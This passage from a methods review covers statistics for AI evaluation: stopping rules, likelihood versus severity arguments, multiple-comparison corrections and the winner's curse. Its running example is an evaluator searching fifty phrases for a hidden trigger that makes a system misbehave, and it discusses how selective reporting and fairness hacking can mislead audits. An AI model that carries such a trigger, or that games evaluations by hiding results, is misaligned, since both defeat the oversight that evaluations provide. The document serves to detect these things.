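Other sequential methods for AI evaluation aim to save computation and don't control the rate of false alarms. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a software package that stops testing when the 97% credible interval for a system's performance (a range that contains the true value with 97% posterior probability) is narrower than a chosen width, 0.05 by default. If estimated performance is below 1%, the package multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the chosen width, so that testing doesn't stop before a rare success has had a chance to appear.

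Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. Every evaluation ran in full, and the package recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the scores at those stopping points differed from the full scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 was inconclusive in three settings, though a pooled analysis of all nine found no meaningful difference.

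A narrow interval can still miss the true value. In one set of simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so rejecting a null value because it falls outside such an interval doesn't give a 6% error rate. The package also uses a prior for individual questions that depends on the results, and Pilditch acknowledges that the usual Bayesian argument for ignoring the stopping rule does not strictly apply there. This dependence is probably minor in practice, because by the tenth run of a question, the part of the prior that depends on the data is worth at most about a quarter of an observation. The decision to stop a whole task uses a fixed prior instead.

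*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above some threshold. It needs fewer responses to reach a given accuracy because, after each response, it chooses the prompt for which another response should most reduce the posterior variance of that count. A prompt that has passed nineteen times out of twenty needs little further testing if the threshold is 0.5, but much more if it is 0.95.

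In a later revision of the paper, Kher and colleagues compare this method with cycling through all the prompts in order. Their method needed 43% to 44% fewer responses on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, and over 50% fewer on a benchmark that compares two chatbots. On a set of harmful requests, with a threshold of 0.95, it did not clearly reduce the number of responses, because the system refused most of the requests at rates too close to the threshold to classify quickly as above or below it. With thresholds of 0.8 or lower, it needed 54% to 84% fewer responses on the same requests. The method assumes that prompts are independent, and like Pilditch's, it doesn't bound how often an evaluator would report a behaviour that isn't there.

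## Philosophical arguments over whether the search counts as evidence

Suppose two evaluators have the same results for the fifty phrases in Example B, and phrase 17 scored highest, with z = 3. One evaluator had written down before the test that phrase 17 would work. The other had no particular phrase in mind and picked phrase 17 after seeing the results. Both compare the hypothesis that only phrase 17 works with the null and get a likelihood ratio of 90. Philosophers of statistics disagree about whether the two have equally strong evidence.

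### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, they do. The principle holds that all the evidence in a set of data is contained in the probabilities that the competing hypotheses give to those data. A constant that multiplies all these probabilities makes no difference. If two results x and y satisfy

P(x | r) = c × P(y | r) for every rate r

then x and y are the same evidence about r.

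A forum post, *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, discusses a standard example in which six coin flips give five heads and then a tail. The one-sided p-value is 7/64, or 0.11, if the experimenter planned to flip six times, and 1/32, or 0.03, if the plan was to flip until the first tail. But if r is the probability of heads, the likelihoods under the two plans are 6r⁵(1 − r) and r⁵(1 − r), and the 6 cancels from every likelihood ratio. The post began as an attempt to show that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was wrong to use this example in favour of Bayesian statistics, but its author found while writing it that Yudkowsky was right.

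For Bayesians, the likelihood principle follows from Bayes's theorem, because the data affect the posterior odds only through the likelihoods. The principle makes both the sampling plan and the history of a hypothesis irrelevant. The fifty results have the same probability under phrase 17 whether the evaluator thought of the phrase before or after the test.

### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, rejects the likelihood principle. In her account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data agree with the claim and the test had a high probability of producing worse agreement if the claim were false. This probability, called the severity, depends on results that could have occurred but didn't, and the likelihood principle excludes such results.

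If no phrase works, the evaluator with the envelope had a 99.9% chance of seeing a z below 3 for phrase 17. The evaluator who searched had a 93.5% chance of seeing all fifty results stay below 3. With 500 phrases, that chance would drop to 51%, so the search would produce an equally impressive trigger from noise about half the time.

Mayo's own example is a clinical trial that finds no benefit. The investigator then searches the unblinded data until he finds a subgroup of treated patients who did better than the controls. The Bayes factor for a benefit in that subgroup may be high, but Mayo asks how often the method would find a subgroup with a high Bayes factor if the drug did nothing. If it often would, she denies that the result is evidence of a benefit. She counts every subgroup because any of them could have led the investigator to mistake chance for a real effect.

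The extreme case comes from the statistician George Barnard, who observed in 1972 that any null hypothesis has a rival, "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". In Example A, the exact sequence of 100 choices has probability 1 under this rival and 1/2¹⁰⁰ under the null, so the likelihood ratio is about 10³⁰ in the rival's favor.

A Bayesian can answer Barnard by giving all such rivals equal weight. There is one for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so together their Bayes factor against the null is exactly 1 whatever the system does. But someone who compares likelihoods without priors can't give this answer. Barnard, Ian Hacking and Allan Birnbaum supported comparing likelihoods alone early on, but Mayo reports that all three had rejected it by about 1972, mainly because it gave no general control over the probability of a wrong conclusion.

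### Comparisons that leave out the true account

Mayo's other complaint applies even without a search. If two hypotheses are non-exhaustive, meaning both could be false, a Bayes factor can strongly favour one merely because the other is worse. She calls it a fallacy to treat this as good evidence for the favoured hypothesis.

Suppose an evaluator compares "the system complies with 90% of forbidden requests" with "it never complies", and the system complies with 30 requests out of 100. A single instance of compliance gives the second hypothesis a likelihood of zero, so the Bayes factor for the first is infinite. But the data are nearly 10⁴⁵ times more likely under a rate of 30% than under 90%, so the 90% hypothesis looks good only in comparison with "never".

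Averaging over all the rates would avoid this mistake. Mayo accepts that such a test is formally exhaustive, but objects that its result depends on how the analyst spreads the prior across the rates, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. She also defines exhaustiveness relative to a statistical model. A severe test within a model that assumes independent choices does not show that the choices were independent, so she requires separate checks of such assumptions.

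### Severity in Bayesian terms

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that severity matters but place it in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. In their view a severe test compares hypotheses with specific and clearly different predictions, so that strong evidence one way or the other is likely. They measure this by the expected size of the log Bayes factor,

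E|ln B| = Σ p(y) × |ln B(y)|

where the sum runs over the possible data sets y, and p(y) is the probability of each one before the experiment, averaged over the competing hypotheses.

Their example involves two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. A vague hypothesis holds that the first treatment succeeds less than half the time and the second more than half. A specific one puts the success rates at 20–30% and 70–80%. Each is compared with a model in which all pairs of rates are equally probable. If 5 of 20 patients recover under the first treatment and 15 of 20 under the second, the Bayes factor is 3.9 for the vague hypothesis and 16.5 for the specific one. The Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis can't exceed 4, because that hypothesis covers a quarter of the possible pairs. The limit for the specific one is 100. Before any data are collected, the expected size of the log Bayes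 factor is 3.14 for the vague hypothesis and 6.32 for the specific one. The specific hypothesis also loses support much faster when its prediction is wrong.

Van Dongen and colleagues also want the design to limit misleading evidence. They consider a comparison of two groups of 36 people whose true means differ by 0.4 standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the Bayes factor would wrongly favour the null in 9.6% of such experiments and be inconclusive in 55.1%. With 190 people per group, these figures fall to 0.2% and 1%.

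All this happens before the data come in. Van Dongen and colleagues concede that afterwards, the Bayesian assessment of the evidence is the same whether or not the test was severe. Mayo used this concession against them in an early reply on her blog, *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022). Data dredging leaves the Bayes factor unchanged, so she argues that an account relying on Bayes factors cannot meet even the minimal requirements of a severe test.

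In her 2025 article, Mayo also argues that van Dongen and colleagues are inconsistent. They propose that we have evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor passes a threshold and the probability of misleading evidence for the claim, assuming its competitor is true, is low. But if all the evidence is in the Bayes factor, the second condition cannot be necessary. Example B supports her. With a threshold of 10, the probability of misleading evidence is 1.2% for a phrase named in advance and 44% for the best of fifty. The same ratio of 90 for phrase 17 would therefore meet the condition for an evaluator who named the phrase in advance and probably fail it for one who searched all fifty. Van Dongen and colleagues can keep the condition as advice on design or count the search as part of the evidence, but the likelihood principle rules out the second option.

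Van Dongen and colleagues give their own counterexample, based on one of Mayo's illustrations. A plant normally discharges water at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 degrees would be an emergency. A hundred measurements have a mean of 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true temperature is above 150 has a severity of 0.98, while the claim that it is above 153 has a severity of 0.16. They point out that the 0.16 would not change if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, although a mean of 152 would then clearly call for action. They conclude that severity leaves out the context.

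Mayo answers that in this case the test result would still be 50 standard errors above normal, and that one would first suspect the instruments. Inferring 153 degrees because it fits better than 100 would again be the fallacy of the non-exhaustive comparison. Her argument is stronger. The likelihood ratio for 153 degrees is 4.5 against 150 and more than 10⁵⁸⁶ against 100, but 152 fits better than any of them. A Bayesian who gave all temperatures equal prior density would also put the probability of a temperature above 153 at 16%, whatever temperature was normal for the plant. Whether to act on that probability depends on the consequences of acting or not acting.

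However, Mayo overstates her case on error rates. She argues that a researcher who keeps sampling can always obtain strong Bayes factor evidence against a true null, but her calculation places the alternative at the observed mean, so it gives the best score any alternative mean could get. She also says the 1/c bound on misleading ratios holds only for two fully specified hypotheses, but as shown earlier, it also holds for averages against a simple null when the weights are fixed in advance.

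### Dienes on families of tests

The psychologist Zoltan Dienes (2016), in *How Bayes factors change scientific practice*, objects that corrections for multiple tests make the verdict on one theory depend on data unrelated to it. If the evaluator with the envelope had tested only phrase 17, a colleague's tests of forty-nine other phrases would not seem a reason to doubt the result. Someone must also decide which tests form a family, just as physicists correcting for the look-elsewhere effect must decide what counts as "elsewhere".

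Dienes imagines six studies of whether hints about "closing" make customers close a sale faster. Five use different hints and find no effect. In the sixth, the salesperson makes gestures like a closing door, and sales close 10 seconds faster, with a standard error of 5. The Bayes factor for an effect of these gestures is 3.72. A Bonferroni correction for six tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.008, and the result would not be significant. Dienes does not adjust the Bayes factor, since it correctly describes the evidence about gestures. But across all six studies, the Bayes factor for the general theory that such hints work is 0.30, which is evidence against it. A researcher who published only the sixth study would mislead readers about the general theory, and Dienes says Bayesian methods cannot make up for the five unpublished studies.

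The answer depends on what the general theory predicts. Pooling the studies gives 0.30, which suits a theory that all the hints work about equally well. If the theory is instead that exactly one of the six works, with equal weight on each, and the other five studies each found a difference of zero, the Bayes factor is the mean of the six separate ones, or 0.88. In Example B, pooling would almost completely miss a real trigger. If phrase 17 has z = 3 and the others average zero, the pooled z is only 3/√50, or 0.42. The right general hypothesis there is "one of these phrases works", which has a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Dienes therefore replaces a decision about families with a decision about theories. This is an improvement because the evaluator has to state what each theory predicts, but it still leaves room for judgment.

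Dienes also denies that it matters when someone thought of a hypothesis. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1859, but it still counted strongly in favour of Einstein's theory in 1915 because the theory had independent motivation. Dienes thinks an advance prediction impresses us because it usually comes from a simple theory, while an explanation made up afterwards could usually have fitted the opposite result too.

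Naming a phrase in a sealed envelope before testing can justify a higher prior for that phrase, which explains part of the intuition that the envelope matters. Suppose that, when one of fifty phrases is a trigger, evaluators who name a phrase in advance are right one time in five. If the envelope names phrase 17, that phrase should get a prior weight of 0.2 instead of 0.02. At even prior odds on the null, the posterior probability that phrase 17 is a trigger after z = 3 is then about 93%, compared with about 55% for an evaluator who searched, even though the likelihood ratio is the same in both cases.

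### Whether a small prior corrects for the search

Bayesians usually reply that the hypothesis about the dredged subgroup should have had a small prior probability. Mayo allows that a small prior might block the conclusion but thinks this reply misidentifies the problem. She argues that the search reduces the test's capacity to reveal an error, even if the hypothesis it finds is perfectly believable. She adds that lowering a prior because of the planned experiment is incoherent by Bayesian standards, and quotes the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who asked why knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

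The objection about coherence applies to an evaluator who starts with a larger prior for phrase 17 and cuts it only after learning how many phrases a colleague tested. It does not apply to a full analysis of Example B, where phrase 17 has a prior probability of 1% because it is one of fifty equally suspected phrases. That prior stays the same whether the evaluator plans to test one phrase or all fifty.

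The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In each row of this table, phrase 17 has z = 3 and a likelihood ratio of 90, and the null has a prior probability of one half:

| Situation | Severity | Posterior probability that phrase 17 works |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase 17 is the only suspect, and the evaluator tests it | 99.9% | 99% |
| Fifty phrases are equally suspect, and the evaluator tests only phrase 17 | 99.9% | 48% |
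| Fifty phrases are equally suspect, and the evaluator tests them all | 93.5% | about 55% |

Testing the other forty-nine phrases lowers the severity but slightly raises the probability that phrase 17 works, because it eliminates most of the rival phrases. In the second row, the severity is as high as in the first, although phrase 17 has many untested rivals. Mayo would not object, since she says severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. But an evaluator deciding whether to investigate phrase 17 further needs the probability.

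Mayo herself accepts that searching can help. In her 2025 talk *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, she gives the example of police searching a DNA database for a match to a crime-scene sample. Somebody committed the crime, so there is no risk of inventing an effect, and a reliable procedure finds the source. The equivalent in Example B would be knowing that one of the fifty phrases is a trigger. The null would then have a prior probability of zero, and the probability that phrase 17 is the trigger would be about 80%.

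The full Bayesian analysis therefore already corrects for the search, through the weights. When the evaluator fixed a complete list before the test and reports every result, the two sides still disagree about what evidence means, but neither would let the evaluator present the ratio of 90 as if phrase 17 had been the only phrase suspected. The disagreement has practical consequences when the list was incomplete or not fixed before the test, or when some results go unreported.

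### When the report contains only the winner

In the discussion under *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!*, commenters debated Yudkowsky's claim that no one can "hack" a likelihood ratio without outright lying. One commenter agreed with the narrow point about likelihood ratios but objected that most p-hacking is selective reporting, which Bayesian methods do not prevent. For example, someone could flip ten coins and show only the heads. Another commenter replied that a scientific paper implicitly promises to disclose all relevant information, so leaving results out is a form of lying, and that a Bayesian who sees all the data will not go wrong. The objector answered that omission is different from lying, and that null results often stay unpublished without any author deceiving anyone.

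The coin example can be worked out. Suppose a reader sees four heads and compares a coin that lands heads 80% of the time with a fair one. Taken at face value, the report gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6⁴, or 6.6, in favour of the biased coin. If the reader knows that there were ten flips and that the report left out the tails, the correct ratio is

(0.8⁴ × 0.2⁶) / 0.5¹⁰ = 0.027

which favours the fair coin by 37 to 1. The likelihood principle does not tell the reader to ignore this kind of selection, because the selection changes the probability of the report under each hypothesis. Both commenters are right on this point. Full disclosure prevents the error, and nothing in a likelihood ratio reveals whether disclosure was full.

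In Example B, leaving out the other phrases causes a different problem. The ratio for phrase 17 is 90 whether or not the report mentions them, but a reader who doesn't know how many there were can't work out the weight. A reader who assumes that phrase 17 was the only candidate will calculate a probability of 99%.

Mayo's talk *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* extends the worry to audits of AI systems. It cites Zhou and Joachims on how a developer can search through a person's characteristics until some correlation seems to justify an automated decision, and Meding and Hagendorff on "fairness hacking", in which an auditor tries several protected attributes or fairness measures and reports a convenient one. Such a search can also hide real unfairness. If a system is unfair and each of five independent tests has a 50% chance of detecting it, there is a 97% chance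 that at least one test will miss it, and the developer can report that one. Mayo concludes that critics of such practices already reason as she does, because they object that the method could easily have produced the same defence for a bad system.

Researchers have the same freedom when choosing an analysis. Dienes calls exploiting this freedom "B-hacking" and imagines ten equally reasonable ways to analyse a data set, nine of which support the null. A researcher who reports only the tenth presents a correctly calculated Bayes factor that misrepresents the data. Preregistration would make that outcome unlikely, but the researcher might, by bad luck, have registered the tenth analysis. Dienes therefore wants the data to be public as well.

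### When the list comes after the data

An evaluator may also read transcripts, notice odd behaviour after a certain phrase, and only then write a list of fifty phrases that includes it. Equal weights on this list give the phrase 1/50 of the alternative's prior probability. But if any of 5,000 phrases in the transcripts could have attracted attention in the same way, a weight of 1/5,000 would better reflect the search. With a likelihood ratio of 90 and even prior odds between the alternative and the null, the posterior odds for the phrase against the null are 1.8 with the first weight and 0.018 with the second.

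Dienes calls it "the Bayesian way of cheating" to use the data to decide what a general theory predicts and then test the theory on the same data. He allows a researcher to test the specific hypothesis the data suggested, provided nobody confuses it with the general theory. In Example A, 7.49 is therefore a legitimate Bayes factor for "the rate is exactly 0.6", even if that rate came from the data, but not for "the system has a preference". Dienes says an arbitrary version of a theory has no more scientific interest than any other.

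This defence is logically sound but hard to apply, because evaluators who have already seen the results must work out what prior they would have held beforehand. Mayo's approach is also hard to apply here, because nobody knows how many phrases the evaluator would have noticed, and the error rate can't be calculated without that. She classes a selection as biasing if it makes severity impossible to assess, which justifies rejecting the claim for now but does not supply the error rate.

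Testing the one phrase on fresh data largely removes the problem, because the new test involves only that phrase. A second result of z = 3 multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 162 if the starting weight was 1/50 and to 1.6 if it was 1/5,000. The fresh test has a severity of 99.9% with either weight, but a Bayesian who started from the smaller one would want a third test.

### When the true account is not on the list

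Weights cannot make up for a missing explanation because, as Mayo notes, any parameter value the analyst excludes has a posterior probability of zero, whatever the data.

Suppose that no phrase in Example B is a special trigger, but that any unusual text makes the behaviour slightly more frequent, so that all fifty results have a mean of 1 instead of 0. In half of such tests, the phrase with the highest z will score above 3.2. That phrase alone then raises the equal-weight Bayes factor for "one of these triggers works" above 3.3. At even prior odds, the evaluator would report a probability of at least 77% for a false hypothesis. The null is also false, and the hypothesis of a general shift would typically fit better than the null by a factor of about 7 × 10¹⁰.

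Van Dongen and colleagues argue that a theory must always be tested against an explicit rival, but this doesn't help if nobody has thought of the right one. Mayo sees an advantage in significance tests because they can check a model's assumptions without a specified alternative, and she cites the Bayesian statistician George Box in support. Here, a simple check of the average of the fifty results would reject both hypotheses without identifying the correct one. The average would be about 1, which is seven standard errors from the zero expected under the null and nearly as far from the 0.06 expected if a single trigger works. An evaluator who then thinks of the general shift has taken the idea from the data, and can test it by running a new set of unusual but harmless phrases.

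## Simulation studies of corrections for many comparisons

An evaluator who has a list of p-values and no prior weights can still correct for the number of tests. Corrections differ in the kind of error they limit, and some also use the relations between the tests. Researchers can rarely tell from formulas alone how a correction performs on realistic evaluation data, so they simulate data for which they know the right answer, apply the correction, and count the mistakes.

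### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose an evaluator tests a system for eight unwanted behaviours and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest: 0.001, 0.007, 0.008, 0.026, 0.030, 0.045, 0.21 and 0.60. Six are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and only the first behaviour's p-value is below that threshold. The correction controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across the eight tests, at 5%.

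The Holm correction controls the same error rate but relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/8.
2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/7, the one after that with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails, and announce only the behaviours before it.

The second p-value passes (0.007 against 0.00714) and so does the third (0.008 against 0.00833), but the fourth fails (0.026 against 0.01). Holm therefore rejects the null for three behaviours, while Bonferroni rejects it for one, with the same guarantee. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that m of the eight nulls are true. When Holm first rejects a true null, it has already rejected at most the 8 − m false ones, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/m. The probability that any of the m true nulls has a p-value that small is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%, whether or not the tests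 are independent.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of false positives among the announced findings. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with a threshold of i × 0.05/8 and finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. The announced findings are the behaviour with that p-value and all behaviours with smaller p-values.

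| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | all three |
| 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.0125 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.008 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.026 | 0.00625 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 0.030 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.03125 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
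| 0.045 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.0375 | none |
| 0.21 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.04375 | none |
| 0.60 | 0.00625 | stopped | 0.0500 | none |

The fourth p-value misses its own threshold, but Benjamini–Hochberg announces it anyway because the fifth passes.

If all the nulls are true, every announcement is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates differ when some effects are real. Suppose 40 of 50 independent tests have strong real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg then tests the other ten at a threshold of about 0.04, so the probability of at least one false positive is about 34%, although on average only 1% of the announcements are false. That is acceptable for a list of suspects that the evaluator will test again on fresh data, but less so if one false accusation would do serious harm. Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee on the false discovery rate requires the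 tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

None of the three corrections uses prior odds, so a far-fetched behaviour and a likely one face the same thresholds.

### Corrections that use the correlation between tests

Because dividing by the number of tests is too strict when they overlap, resampling methods learn the amount of overlap from the data. The Westfall–Young method, applied to models that answered the same questions, works like this:

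1. For each question, shuffle the scores among the models. This removes any real difference between the models but keeps the scores for each question together.
2. Recompute all the p-values and record the smallest.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. The corrected p-value for the strongest result is the proportion of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was at least as small as the observed one.

The method then removes the strongest result and repeats the comparison for the rest, much as Holm does. The Romano–Wolf method also works down from the strongest result, but it resamples whole questions with replacement, centres the differences at zero, and records the largest test statistic. Both methods aim to control the family-wise error rate. If the eight tests were exact copies, the corrected p-value would equal the original, and if they were independent, it would be close to the Šidák value.

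Shaffer's procedure uses the logical relations among the null hypotheses instead of resampling. If models A and B differ, model C can't equal both, so at most one of the two remaining nulls can be true. After the first rejection among three models, Shaffer's procedure therefore tests the next null at 0.05, while Holm's would use 0.05/2.

### Four models and six comparisons

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Over 2,000 repetitions, uncorrected tests of the six pairs of models at the 5% level found at least one false difference 19.2% of the time, and Bonferroni reduced this to 4.2%. For six independent uncorrected tests, the rate would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.

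Mandujano Reyes attributes the gap to positive correlation, since each model appears in three of the six pairs. That overlap is enough to explain almost all of the gap. For six normal tests among four models with equal and independent errors, the exact probability of at least one false positive is 20.3%. With ten models and 45 pairs, it is about 63%, compared with 90% under the independence formula, so an uncorrected ranking of ten equal models will still usually contain at least one false claim.

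A single F-test of whether all four models are equal (a repeated-measures analysis of variance) had an error rate of 5.2%. The test protects against false claims only when all the models are equal. If one is clearly worse, the F-test will detect the difference, and uncorrected tests among the other three will then produce a false positive about 12% of the time. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends corrected pairwise tests after a significant F-test.

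The same paper compares six older open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subject areas. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly at the 5% level before correction, but only three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three narrowly missed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 under a mixed model, which treats questions and subjects as random effects, with a p-value of 0.0034.

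### Error rates and power over 3 to 20 groups

The most extensive comparison is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which introduces the evalstats software package. The simulations cover 3, 5, 10 and 20 groups (models or prompts) tested on the same 15 to 1,000 items, with 500 repetitions per condition. Power here means the probability that the truly best group differs significantly from every other group, which is a demanding standard.

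| Correction | Family-wise error, pass/fail scores | Family-wise error, continuous scores | Power, pass/fail scores | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 4.9% | 22.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 3.5% | 26.0% | 45.5% |

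Ratings from 1 to 5 gave similar results to continuous scores. The error rates come from data with no real differences, where Benjamini–Hochberg also controls the family-wise error rate. Its low error rates therefore don't show that it would control the family-wise error rate when some groups differ.

Choosing a better correction than Bonferroni adds only about two percentage points of power. Holm and Shaffer become stricter than necessary as the number of groups grows. For continuous scores, their error rate falls from 4.2% with three groups to 2.3% with twenty, while Westfall–Young stays at about 5%. But Westfall–Young has no more power than Shaffer's procedure, which is far faster to compute. With pass/fail scores, some of the strictness comes from the underlying test, which had an error rate of only 1.9% for a single comparison on samples of 20 to 100 items.

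On results from real benchmarks with three or five groups, the corrections in the table had only 12% to 15% power. Romano–Wolf's error rate was 7.8% with ten questions but below 5% with fifteen or more. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's correction for fewer items or whenever any group has fewer than five results of the rarer kind, such as three failures in 80 tests. Evaluators who look for rare behaviours will often have groups with so few.

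Arawjo also tested simultaneous confidence intervals, which should all contain their true differences in 95% of data sets. Šidák intervals did so in 98% of cases for pass/fail scores, 97% for continuous scores and 96% for ratings. Their lowest coverage in any single condition was just under 90%. Max-T, a bootstrap method that should benefit from correlated tests, averaged 86% coverage on pass/fail data with real differences, and in one condition its intervals contained all the true differences 3% of the time.

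The Šidák intervals were also 2% to 9% narrower than Bonferroni's when the groups did not differ. The correction itself can't explain this. With twenty groups there are 190 pairs, so the thresholds are 0.00027 for Šidák and 0.00026 for Bonferroni, and that difference changes the width of a normal interval by less than 1%. Something else in the two implementations must differ, so these widths are no reason to prefer Šidák.

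All these corrections assume that each p-value is valid on its own. That assumption can fail when a language model grades the outputs, as in many evaluations, because its scores may be biased towards one group. Arawjo found that t-tests on raw judge scores rejected a true null 15% of the time on average in simulations, and 57% of the time on real judge data in a deliberately hard setup where a different judge scored each group. A method that estimates the judge's bias from a random sample of human grades reduced these rates to about 5% and 6%. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests does not remove this bias, and larger samples make the resulting false difference look more significant.

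### The winner's curse

Searching for the best result also inflates its reported size. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same system, each with a true accuracy of 30%, and tests each on 400 questions. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points. On average, the highest of twenty independent normal values lies 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt will seem to score about 34.3%. If the prompts share questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess halves to about 2.1 points. This bias, called the winner's curse, affects the estimate even if the evaluator runs no significance test.

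Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using MMLU-Pro questions in mathematics and law. Random search and the prompt-optimisation tool DSPy produced shortlists of prompts for eleven open models at four budgets. The simplest way to report the result is to score every shortlisted prompt on one pool of questions and publish the highest score. A more careful evaluator splits the pool, picks the best-scoring prompt on one half, scores it on the other, and averages over ten such splits.

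Zhang and colleagues propose a third method, called SIREN. It also splits the questions repeatedly, but it gives every prompt a weight that rises smoothly with its score in one half, and then averages the scores from the other half with those weights. Their main tables measure all methods against the value that this weighted rule would give over very many splits:

| Questions and search method | Highest score on the same data | Winner scored on held-out halves | Difference |
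|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | 0.93 |

(Figures are percentage points above the reference, averaged over models and budgets.)

The first column overstates the winner's curse. With the settings in these experiments, a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only 1.1 times the other's weight, so the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlist. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore the best prompt's real advantage over the average one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules. The last column better measures the effect of reusing the data. Its values are 0.7 to 0.9 points, which include a small loss from choosing the winner on only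 half the questions.

A bias of this size matters when the differences are small. For one model, the default prompt scored 19.6% in mathematics. After tuning with DSPy at the second-lowest budget, the highest score on the same data was 21.4%, an apparent gain of 1.8 points, but the reference value was 19.3%. In separate simulations, the bias grew with the number of candidates. Confidence intervals for the winner were also too narrow when two candidates were nearly tied. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% under smooth weighting. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another.

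### Repeated benchmarks

*Balance of Benchmarks* deals with a kind of multiplicity that none of these corrections address. When someone ranks models by averaging many benchmarks, listing a benchmark twice doubles its influence, just as extra spellings of a trigger phrase add to the phrase's weight in Example B.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use written descriptions of the benchmarks to give each pair a similarity k between 0 and 1. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks on the list, including itself. If two benchmarks are unrelated to the rest of the list, adding the second raises their total weight by (1 − k)/(1 + k), which is 0 for an exact copy, 1/3 for a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for two unrelated benchmarks.

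They tested the rule on 148 benchmarks with developer-published scores for 354 model configurations. When they duplicated existing benchmarks and their scores, models moved by an average of 0.63 ranks under this rule and 1.95 under equal weights. However, the rule predicted rankings on unseen benchmarks no better than equal weighting did. The benefit can also reverse if developers report different benchmarks for different models, unless each model's weights are based on its own reported benchmarks. An evaluator could apply the same rule to similar trigger phrases, provided someone chooses the similarity measure before seeing the results.

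### Hierarchical shrinkage

A hierarchical model takes a different approach to many comparisons. It assumes that the true effects of the groups come from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and it estimates both from all the data. If a group's observed result is y with standard error σ, the model's estimate is

μ + s(y − μ), where s = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If the groups differ little compared with the noise, s is close to 0 and the model pulls every estimate towards the mean. If they differ a lot, s is close to 1 and the estimates barely move.

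This makes differences between groups harder to establish. The model multiplies the estimated difference between two groups by s but its standard deviation only by √s. If μ and τ are treated as known, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only when the ordinary z exceeds 1.96/√s. That threshold is 2.2 when τ is twice the standard error, 2.8 when they are equal, and 4.4 when τ is half the standard error. It depends on how much the groups really vary, whereas the Bonferroni threshold rises with the number of comparisons, from 2.6 for six to 3.3 for 45.

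Gelman, Hill and Yajima argued in 2012 that analysts who fit a hierarchical model usually need no separate correction. The usual corrections only widen the intervals, whereas a hierarchical model changes the estimates themselves and so also counters the winner's curse. If the assumed distribution of effects is right, the posterior probabilities are calibrated even for a group that the evaluator picked because it scored highest. The model is not designed to hold the family-wise error rate or false discovery rate at a fixed level, so its protection depends on how accurate that assumption is.

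### HiBayES and its model comparisons

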